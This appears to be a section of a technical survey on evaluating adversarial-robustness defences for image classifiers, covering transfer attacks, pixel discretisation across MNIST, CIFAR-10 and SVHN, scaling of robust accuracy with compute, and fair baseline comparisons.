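PubDef narrows the threat model further, to an attacker who can download any public model and attack it but can't train a network or send many queries. Sitawarin and colleagues chose these limits to match what a model's owner can enforce by other means, such as hiding the weights, returning only labels and watching for suspicious queries.

With a fixed list of public models and known attacks, the attacker has a finite number of options. The training objective adds up the losses on ordinary images and on each kind of transferred image:

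$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i \, L(\theta, x_i', y)\Big]$$

Here x′ᵢ is the image that option i produces, and πᵢ is the weight given to that option. Because x′ᵢ doesn't depend on the weights θ, unlike the images in ordinary adversarial training, the program can compute every x′ᵢ before training starts.

Sitawarin and colleagues first trained four separate networks, each against one public source. If the attacker chooses a source at random and the defender chooses a network at random, both with the best possible probabilities, average accuracy is 73.0%. One network trained against all four sources scored over 90% against each, so they used a single network.

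For CIFAR-10, the defence was trained against PGD images from four public models: an ordinary one, one adversarially trained under ℓ∞, one adversarially trained under ℓ2, and one trained to handle blurred or noisy images. It was then tested with 11 attacks on each of 24 public models (264 combinations), and the worst result was reported.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | Worst of the transfer attacks |
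|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, none | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The adversarially trained networks used for comparison are the best on RobustBench that share PubDef's architecture. Against this attacker, PubDef's accuracy is higher than theirs by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. It also keeps nearly all of the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training loses.

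PubDef also did well against attacks it hadn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, its worst score was 90.3% against the four combinations used in training and 88.6% against all 264. But the unfamiliar sources came from the same four groups as the training sources. The worst score dropped by 28.5 points when Sitawarin and colleagues left the ℓ2 model out of training, and by 31.7 points when they left out the model for blurred and noisy pictures. PubDef may therefore need retraining whenever someone publishes a new kind of robust model.

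The defence's resistance to query-based attacks comes mostly from added noise. Without noise, it kept 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack with 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. With noise of 0.02, it scored 79.8% and adversarial training scored 78.9%.

### Is a black-box claim enough?

Black-box robustness matters in practice because a company that runs a classifier on its own servers doesn't hand out the weights. Many attackers also lack the skill or money for more than a transfer attack with downloaded tools. Such a company has a good reason to choose PubDef's 96.1% clean accuracy over 85.3%.

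White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so its protection fails completely if the weights leak. Weights are especially hard to keep secret when the classifier runs on customers' devices. Liang and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered Google's filter for phishing pages. Sitawarin and colleagues cite this case and recommend PubDef only where the owner can keep the weights secret.

An attacker may be able to use a substitute network instead of the real weights. How closely the substitute must match the target, and how much effort it takes to build, depend on what the attacker can learn about the target. In the CIFAR-10 table above, even an undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy when the substitute was built from 1% of the training images (500 pictures), but only 25.9% when it was built from all of them. Keeping the training data private therefore helps against attackers who see only labels.

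Raw class scores reveal much more to an attacker. Hashemi and colleagues used them to attack thermometer encoding without any of the target's training images. They also ran two established black-box attacks that didn't use the scores, and report that these missed adversarial images their own method found. A defence that survives the usual transfer tests may therefore fail if its owner displays confidence values.

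A black-box score is meaningful only if it is reported with the source networks, the attacker's training data, the number of queries and the form of the target's outputs. With these details, it can support a claim about one kind of deployment. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net were presented as robust to white-box attacks, so a black-box score can't make up for their poor white-box results.

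## Do results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support the same conclusions?

Results on the three datasets often support different conclusions. A transformation that works on MNIST can fail on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because almost every MNIST pixel is close to pure black or pure white, while the colours in a photograph take values across the whole range. Plain adversarial training also does better on MNIST. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it kept 91.6% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, but only 45.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.1% on SVHN at 8/255, roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget.

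### One threshold, two kinds of picture

At ε = 0.3, rounding at 0.5 restores every pure black or white pixel. The attacker can change a pixel's rounded value only if its original value lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For example, the attacker can raise a grey pixel from 0.4 to 0.7, so that it rounds to 1 instead of 0.

Tramèr and colleagues report in an appendix to their work on ensemble training that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. That leaves the attacker about 47 of the 784 pixels.

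In a CIFAR-10 photograph, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower a colour value from 0.51 to 0.48, which rounds to 0 instead of 1. The threshold turns a change of 0.03 into a change of 1. Finer rounding makes the jumps smaller but puts more values near a threshold. With 16 equal levels, raising a value from 0.12 to 0.126 crosses the threshold at 0.125 and moves the rounded value by 0.0625.

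With two levels per colour channel, a photograph has only eight possible colours, so the network loses much of what it needs to tell a cat from a dog. Two levels are therefore less suitable for photographs than for MNIST, even though the attacker could push the same share of values across the single threshold, about 6%, if colour values were spread evenly.

### Pixel discretisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10

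Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied this conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. The defences they examined replace each pixel with the nearest of a few permitted values, called codewords. Codewords should be far apart, so that an attacker can't move a pixel from one to another, but close to the original pixels, so that the network can still recognise the picture. Both are possible only if the pixel values form well-separated clusters.

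They attacked the rounded networks with BPDA, using 100 steps on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The networks with rounding in this table had further training on rounded images:

| Dataset, training and budget | Levels per colour | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | no rounding | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | 2 | 99.09% | 80.91% |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | no rounding | 98.40% | 92.72% |
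| MNIST, adversarial, 0.3 | 2 | 98.49% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | no rounding | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | no rounding | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 2 | 78.35% | 38.32% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 16 | 87.65% | 47.18% |

On MNIST, rounding alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 81% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, rounding to two levels lowered an ordinary network's clean accuracy by 15 points, and its robust accuracy was only 46.44% even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. That figure isn't comparable with the 45.50% for adversarial training, because the budgets differ.

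Adding rounding to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points. BPDA only approximates gradients, so a slightly weaker attack could account for a gain that small. On MNIST, rounding raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 97.32% when the group skipped the further training, but there was almost no gain when they included it.

Chen and colleagues also chose codewords for each dataset by picking its most common colours and skipping any too close to one already chosen. With 300 of these codewords, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 46.90%, no better than with simple rounding.

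To explain the difference, they counted how many rounded pictures an attacker can produce from one image. If pixel i can reach |Cᵢ| codewords, the total is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} |C_i|$$

where d is the number of pixels. In the median MNIST image, about 47 pixels can reach both codewords, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, rounded pictures. (The paper gives the product itself as 47, which must be a slip.) In the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codewords, the total is 300²⁷⁶, a number with 684 digits. Thermometer encoding divides pixel values into levels too, so the same argument applies to it.

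At smaller budgets, an MNIST image often has few enough possible outcomes that all of them can be checked. By doing this, Chen and colleagues proved that their defence correctly classifies 96.43% of test images under any attack with a budget of 0.1. At 0.3 they could prove this for only 4.31%, because most images had too many possible outcomes to check. The 97.32% at that budget is therefore only an upper bound.

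### Are the pixels responsible, or the task?

MNIST could also be easier to defend because digits are simpler than animals and vehicles. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, separated these explanations by changing the pixel values while keeping the task the same. They trained a network with a method that proves an upper limit on its error under attack. The proven limit was 37.70% on the original MNIST images and 3.00% on versions rounded to pure black and white, which look almost the same.

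They also blurred MNIST images to different degrees, pushed CIFAR-10 pixel values towards 0 or 1, and trained new networks on each version. Networks with ordinary training kept about the same clean accuracy, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks changed considerably. Even brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images affected robust accuracy.

A calculation based on one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. If the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, the attacker can push about 6% of images across that boundary. If it depends on whether all the values add up to more than 1,536, almost every image is vulnerable, because the total typically differs from 1,536 by about 16 and the attacker can shift it by 96. A perfect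 classifier for clean images exists in both cases.

Network architecture doesn't explain the gap between the datasets either. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained three architectures on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the MNIST networks were more robust at every training stage examined except the first epoch of one architecture.

SVHN is a further check because it has the same ten digits as MNIST but shows them in colour photographs. The SVHN score under adversarial training is 47.1%, close to the CIFAR-10 score and far from the MNIST one, which suggests that pixel values matter more than the choice of classes. The check is imperfect because house numbers are also harder to read than handwritten digits on a plain background. Ding and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for the sensitivity they found.

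### How much training data each dataset needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied all three datasets and proposed that networks need more images to learn robustness than the ordinary task. On MNIST, adversarial training gave about 90% accuracy under attack on test images, with only a small gap between training and test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was almost perfect on training images but 47% on test images, a gap of about 50 points.

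Their direct comparison of training and test accuracy covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, to see how test accuracy changes as the training set grows. Clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, is too small to show where its robust accuracy would level off.

They also proved that robustness can require more data in a simple model. Each class has a fixed pattern of d values, and each image is its class's pattern plus random noise. At the noise level they chose, a single training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number n needed for robustness satisfies

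$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed budget that isn't too small, n therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of values, whatever learning method is used.

In a second model, meant to resemble MNIST, every value is either −1 or +1. A threshold at 0 then undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single training image is again enough for robustness.

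The group tested this idea by replacing a network's first layer with a fixed threshold layer, which turns each pixel value x into two numbers:

$$\max(x-\varepsilon,\,0) \qquad\qquad \max\big(x-(1-\varepsilon),\,0\big)$$

With ε = 0.3, the layer outputs 0 and 0 for a background pixel, even after an attacker raises it to 0.3. For an ink pixel of 1, it outputs 0.7 and 0.3, which become 0.4 and 0 if an attacker lowers the pixel to 0.7. The layer therefore removes all changes to a pure black background and keeps ink distinguishable from it.

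On MNIST, networks with this layer needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, adding the layer gave nearly the best robust accuracy known at the time, with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

Millions of generated images later raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 70%, which supports the claim that the dataset has too few images. The extra images don't need human labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into ordinary classification error and a measure of whether the output stays the same when the image changes. A network can learn this stability from unlabelled images, which improved robust accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

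### MNIST under other norms

Robustness on MNIST also depends on which changes the attacker may make. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the published network of Mądry and colleagues under three norms. One was ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels, however much each one changes. They compared the network with ordinary networks and with their own model, ABS, which learns to generate images of each digit and picks the digit that best explains the input image.

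| MNIST network | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary training, with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network was the most robust under ℓ∞, the norm used in its training, and the least robust under ℓ0. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for the undefended network.

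Rounding greatly improved ABS under ℓ∞ but halved its accuracy under ℓ2, probably because it lets an attacker flip more pixels within the same ℓ2 budget. Without rounding, turning a black pixel white requires a change of 1, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is enough for two pixels. With rounding at a threshold of 0.5, each pixel needs a change of only 0.5, so the same budget is enough for nine (√(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5).

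The ℓ2 results also show that the network was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' tests with PGD alone suggested. Schott and colleagues' version of that attack left 88% accuracy at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, but a decision-based attack, which uses no gradients, left only 37%, because the network was masking its gradients under ℓ2.

Training on several norms doesn't automatically fix this. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 (the summed size of all the changes) and ℓ2 attacks together still learned thresholds to resist ℓ∞ attacks and had masked gradients under the other two. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a strong correlation between threshold filters in the first layer and weakness to decision-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

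Schott and colleagues say adversarial training does "not much better than simple input binarization". The median smallest ℓ∞ change that fooled the classifier was 0.34 for both defences, but their accuracies differ by 24 percentage points when changes are limited to 0.3. Published accuracies for binarization without adversarial training also vary at that limit. Tramèr and colleagues measured at least 88.6% under one iterative attack, Chen and colleagues 80.91% under BPDA, and Schott and colleagues 64% under their whole set of attacks. The networks differ, but stronger attacks probably explain part of the drop.

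Tramèr and colleagues showed how narrow this robustness is by rotating each digit by 20° before an ℓ∞ attack. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounded network and the adversarially trained one, although both still labelled over 95% of the rotated digits correctly without the attack.

### Different budgets on SVHN

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have fairly settled ℓ∞ budgets, but SVHN does not:

| Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
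|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 0.3 | 8/255 | not used |
| Buckman and colleagues, 2018 | 0.3 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | 0.3 | 2/255 or 8/255, depending on training | not used |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.031 (8/255) | not used |
| Yang and colleagues, 2019 | 0.3 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | not used | 8/255 | 8/255 |
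| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | not used | 8/255 | 8/255 |

Buckman and colleagues reported 59.63% for plain adversarial training at a budget of 12/255, while Yang and colleagues reported 47.1% at 8/255. The score was higher at 12/255 even though that budget permits changes 50% larger, which would be expected to lower it. The tests used different networks, and the attacks ran for 10 steps in Buckman's test and 1,000 in Yang's. Comparing thermometer encoding's 94.77% on SVHN with ME-Net's 69.4% would therefore not show which defence is better.

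Some SVHN results also apply only to a less informed attacker. In *Blind Pre-Processing*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) combined a thermometer code with other transformations and adversarial training, and reported 95.06% on SVHN and 86.66% on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knows the network's weights but not the transformation, which they propose to hide in hardware locked with a secret key, so neither score is evidence of white-box robustness.

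### What recent work still uses

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described above mainly use CIFAR-10, for anything from ranking defences to trying out a new transformation. RobustBench, *Auto-ART*, Scionis and colleagues, and Stalder and colleagues all rely on it rather than MNIST or SVHN.

The older datasets can still be useful for checking a new transformation. Thermometer encoding without adversarial training failed on MNIST under its designers' own attack, before a stronger attack broke it on CIFAR-10. Failure on MNIST can therefore be an early warning, although success there is only weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs. On SVHN, a new defence tested at 8/255 can at least be compared with the 64.01% accuracy that Wang and colleagues reached under AutoAttack using adversarial training alone.

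## How can defences of different architecture and cost be compared fairly?

The fairest way to test a transformation is to train the same network twice, with and without it, on the same images and for the same number of epochs, and then attack each version as hard as possible. Most published tables compare networks that differ in several of these respects, and those differences can change the results by more than the few points claimed for a new defence. If the networks cannot be matched, a comparison can still be useful when it allows for what a larger network, more data or longer training would have achieved without the transformation.

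### Scores copied from other papers

A table can look like a single experiment when its rows come from several. Yang and colleagues compare ME-Net with earlier defences under a transfer attack on CIFAR-10, using seven steps of PGD. The last two columns give the probable origin of each score:

| Defence | Accuracy | Network | Source of the adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 64.2% | wide network of Mądry and colleagues | a copy of that network |
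| Thermometer, ordinary training | 53.5% | wide ResNet of Buckman and colleagues | a copy of that network |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | 77.7% | wide ResNet of Buckman and colleagues | a copy of that network |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 91.8% | ResNet-18 | a copy of ME-Net |

Yang and colleagues give no source for the three older scores in the caption, and the only network they name in the text is a standard ResNet-18. But judging from a side-by-side comparison of the tables, the scores match ones that Mądry and colleagues and Buckman and colleagues had published for their own, wider networks. Yang and colleagues do not state this.

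Each defence may have faced different adversarial images, computed on a copy of that defence. In the transfer tests described earlier, changing the source network moved one MNIST score by almost 20 points, so ME-Net's 14-point lead over thermometer encoding doesn't show which defence is better. A fair transfer test would compute images on several source networks and run all of them against every defence.

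A longer version of the table includes clean accuracy, and its adversarial training row seems to combine results from two networks. The clean accuracy of 79.4% comes from a ResNet-18, but the network that scored 64.2% under transfer attacks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%.

ME-Net's best scores also come from different settings. The network that scored 91.8% keeps 80–100% of the pixels, and 100 steps of white-box BPDA reduced its accuracy to 23.5%. The best white-box score without adversarial training, 40.8%, came from a network that keeps 40–60% of the pixels. That network scored 74.9% under the transfer attack, slightly below thermometer encoding's 77.7%.

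The white-box tests are better designed because Yang and colleagues attacked other groups' released networks themselves instead of copying scores. They had no published baseline for SVHN, so they trained one with the same settings as ME-Net.

### Baselines that could have done better

A new defence looks better when it is compared with a weak plain network. For example, the baseline that Buckman and colleagues replicated scored 8 points below the published one.

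Stopping at the wrong time can cost as much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated ordinary adversarial training and tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and then fell. At a budget of 8/255, the published error rates correspond to these accuracies:

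| Dataset | End of training | Best point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.6% | 56.8% | 8.2 |
| SVHN | 54.4% | 61.0% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.4% | 28.1% | 6.7 |

When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, its robust accuracy also fell during training, from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4% by the end. They conclude that early stopping alone can match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training, and they cite ME-Net among the methods that reported such gains.

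That conclusion fits ME-Net's 7.8-point gain on CIFAR-10 better than its gain on SVHN. The plain SVHN network in the ME-Net tests scored 52.5% after 7 attack steps and 48.4% after 20, while the early-stopped network scored 61.0% after 10. Better stopping might therefore have added about 10 points to the baseline, but ME-Net led by 27 to 31 points in those tests. The networks may differ, and early stopping might also have helped ME-Net, so a fair test has to apply the same stopping rule to ME-Net and the baseline.

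The rule for choosing the best point in training should also use images held back from the training set. Rice and colleagues chose that point by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the result.

Ordinary training settings also affect the comparison. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that papers proposing improvements to adversarial training used very different basic settings. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different value for weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, about as much as the gains reported for many new methods. They chose one set of baseline settings and retrained earlier defences with it.

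Even copying the settings may not be enough to reproduce a published baseline. Stalder and colleagues used exactly the same hyperparameters as the published plain networks, but their networks performed worse. The only difference they know of is that they combined code from two earlier projects. When this happens, it is safer to report both baselines and measure the defence's gain from the higher one.

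### Network size, data and compute

Larger networks and more training images raise robust accuracy without any new defence. To measure this effect, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of wide ResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two match.

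They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With N parameters and D training images, it can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains however large both become. All the constants are estimated in the fit. Worse images raise the second and third terms.

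Image quality also changes the best way to divide extra compute between a larger network and more images. With one of the better generators, the best use of 100 times as much compute is a network about 13 times as large and about 7 times as many images. With the worst generator, it is a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because extra poor images help less.

Earlier record-holding defences did not divide their training compute well between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by one point of robust accuracy, using the same training compute and a network a third of the size. A new defence's one-point lead may therefore come from a better choice of network size and data, even if both defences used the same compute.

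Results from other papers that Stalder and colleagues collected give a rough price for each point. They fitted a straight line to the AutoAttack scores of published CIFAR-10 networks without their transformation:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} \approx 4.21 \, \log_{10} C - 14.98$$

C is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) used in training. Multiplying compute by ten raises the score by 4.2 points, and doubling it raises the score by 1.3. Stalder and colleagues claim a 0.6-point lead over the record, which is about the gain from using 1.4 times the compute.

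They also claim to match competing networks with 15% to 50% of the training compute, but the calculation mistakenly mixes two logarithm bases. The line fits the published scores only with base 10, but they use base e to convert accuracy back into compute. Correcting this would make the saving larger. However, their own scores in the calculation come from AutoAttack without averaging over the noise, which makes the saving look too large.

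### A ceiling near 90%

Training the network that scored 73.71% took more than 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked images would require about 10³⁰ operations, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. Using their formula, they predict that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect images.

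Human accuracy seems to level off at about the same point. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. In one example, people no longer agreed that the altered picture showed a horse. A network that gives the same answer as most people on such an image is still marked wrong.

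The usable range on CIFAR-10 therefore probably ends near 90%, so the best networks can gain about 16 more points, not 26. The study is small, though, and the ceiling may differ between defences. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial images fooled people more often when the attacked network was robust. Each defence is tested on images computed against it, so a more robust one may face more images that people would also see as a different class. Two defences with equal scores could then differ slightly in how often they are wrong by a person's judgement.

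### Training, testing and running costs

A single figure for the computation a defence needs doesn't show who runs it or how often. The designer trains the model once, the tester runs the attack, and the owner runs a small amount of computation for every image the system classifies.

As described earlier, adversarial training with K steps of PGD takes K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes where ordinary training takes one. Counting operations gives a lower figure. A backward pass that computes gradients for both the weights and the features inside the network costs about two forward passes, so an ordinary training step costs three. The attack doesn't need gradients for the weights, so each of its steps costs only about two. The ratio is then

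$$\frac{2K + 3}{3}$$

which is 5.7 for the 7-step attack and 7.7 for a 10-step one. Software that computes the unneeded weight gradients anyway brings the ratio back to K + 1.

For the 10-step TRADES training used in recent work, Bartoldson and colleagues give a ratio of 9, and Stalder and colleagues count 27 forward passes per image. These figures agree, since 27 is nine times three. The 27 passes could consist of 20 for the attack, 1 for the network's output on the original image, and 6 for an update that uses both the original and the altered image.

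Attacks on random defences cost more because they average over draws. The number of pairs per test image is

$$\text{steps} \times \text{draws per step} \times \text{restarts}$$

Stalder and colleagues used 50 steps with two draws each, which comes to 100 pairs. The original test of ME-Net used 1,000 steps with one mask each, and the same amount of computation would cover 25 steps with 40 masks each. A large number of steps therefore doesn't by itself mean that the tester spent the effort where the defence was weak.

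Testing with 100 steps and 40 draws on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 40 million pairs of forward and backward passes, equivalent to about 80 million forward passes. Training the largest network of Stalder and colleagues took about 4 billion, at 27 for each of 150 million images, so the test would add only 2% to the computation. For their 28-10 network with the shorter training, it would add 15%.

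An attack that uses many random draws at each step is much less practical for training than for evaluation. With 40 draws at each of ten steps, one TRADES training step would take about 807 forward passes instead of 27, or 30 times as many. This partly explains why designers of random defences train against attacks much weaker than the ones that later break their defences.

Testers can save time by using a faster attack while they are still choosing between versions. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD to fit their formula because it takes far less compute than AutoAttack and gives scores only about one point higher. They used AutoAttack for the final scores.

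The computation needed to run a defence varies most between transformations. Ten bilateral filters take 3.6 million operations per image, while one forward pass through the 28-4 network takes 1.69 billion. Even 50 filters add only about 1% to the computation for that small network, though they may increase the running time by more because they run one after another. A defence that classifies ten random versions of an image and takes a vote needs ten times as much computation as classifying the image once, so a fair comparison is with a plain network, or a group of them, that uses the same total amount.

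Some of the extra computation also adds very little accuracy. The slow version of ME-Net scored 0.9 points higher than the fast one in the original tests. Chance alone can move a score near 52% by half a point on 10,000 images, so this difference doesn't show that the slow version is better.

### Clean accuracy and the missing undefended network

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, supplies the undefended networks missing from RobustBench. It takes the clean accuracy of each of 186 robust networks and subtracts the clean accuracy of an undefended network. It repeats this with several undefended networks, including the best on record, the median, the best available in the year the robust network appeared, and one with the same architecture.

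| Leaderboard | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The accuracy gap between a defended network and the best undefended one includes both the accuracy lost to the defence and any difference due to architecture. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, comparing networks with the same architecture removes more than a third of the gap. The gap is also smaller for the ten most robust networks there, which trail the best undefended one by 5.85 points on average, about half the average for all 98.

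The architecture-matched figures are only approximate. *VanillaBench* takes its undefended scores from published sources instead of training the networks, and it had to use the score of a related architecture for 94 of the robust networks. For the large 70-16 network, it uses a 40-8 network that scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10, although the 28-10 network, which is much smaller than the 70-16, scores 96.0%. The true accuracy loss for the 70-16 networks is therefore probably larger than stated.

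*VanillaBench* also seems to contain an error on CIFAR-100. It puts the most robust network there, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a stand-in score of 95.34%, which is the 40-8 network's score on CIFAR-10. The gap would be 5.6 points if the comparison used an undefended 28-10 network, which gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The exact matches are the safer figures for this dataset.

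A transformation needs one more undefended network beside it, with the transformation but without adversarial training. The ME-Net tests contain all four combinations for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Here ME-Net keeps 40–60% of the pixels and the attack runs for 100 steps:

| Training | Transformation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | ME-Net | 89.2% | 41.6% |
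| Adversarial | none | 79.4% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial | ME-Net | 84.0% | 53.5% |

The later attack with averaged gradients makes ME-Net's robust scores unreliable, but the clean scores are still informative. ME-Net lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points with ordinary training and raised it by 4.6 points with adversarial training. The rise probably comes from training on ten masked copies of every picture, since deleting half the pixels can't add information about a test image. A plain network trained on the same copies would be a fairer baseline.

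Defences should be compared at matched clean accuracy because an existing defence can be tuned to trade clean accuracy for robustness. In the small TRADES networks described earlier, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.9 points. A transformation that lowers clean accuracy by three points and raises robust accuracy by three may therefore offer no advantage over raising β.

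### A matched comparison worked through

The 28-10 network that Stalder and colleagues trained for longer allows a close match. Both versions trained for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images, and the version with noise and filters has slightly higher clean accuracy (90.52% against 90.12%). A lower β therefore can't explain its lead. The size of that lead depends on the attack and the baseline:

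| Comparison | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both under ordinary AutoAttack | 64.40% | 73.08% | 8.7 |
| Noisy version under AutoAttack with EOT | 64.40% | 70.9% | 6.5 |
| The same, with the baseline that published results predict | about 67.2% | 70.9% | about 3.7 |

The second row shows each version under the form of AutoAttack that is stronger against it. The plain network makes no random choices, so averaging over draws would change nothing.

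The last row corrects for the weak replication. One forward pass through this network takes 10.49 billion operations. Multiplying by 27 passes and by 120 million training images gives 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. For that much computation, the line through published results predicts 67.2%. The line is approximate (it is 0.8 points too low for the published 82-12 network), and the published networks also had somewhat higher clean accuracy than the replicated ones. Still, close to half of the 6.5 points may be due to the weak replication of the baseline.

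The size of the test set adds more uncertainty. Nearly all the scores that Stalder and colleagues measured for their wide ResNets are multiples of 0.04, and rounding can explain the exceptions. A test on 2,500 images would produce this pattern because each image would count for 0.04 points, whereas a test on all 10,000 almost certainly wouldn't. If they used 2,500, the choice of images could easily move each score by 0.9 points. A gain of 6.5 points is too large to be explained this way, and a gain of 3.7 probably is too, but each version was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

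The remaining question is whether the attack on the noisy version was strong enough. A stronger attack would erase the remaining gain if it lowered the 70.9% score by about 4 points. For comparison, an attack that averaged over 40 masks lowered the score of adversarially trained ME-Net by 18 points.
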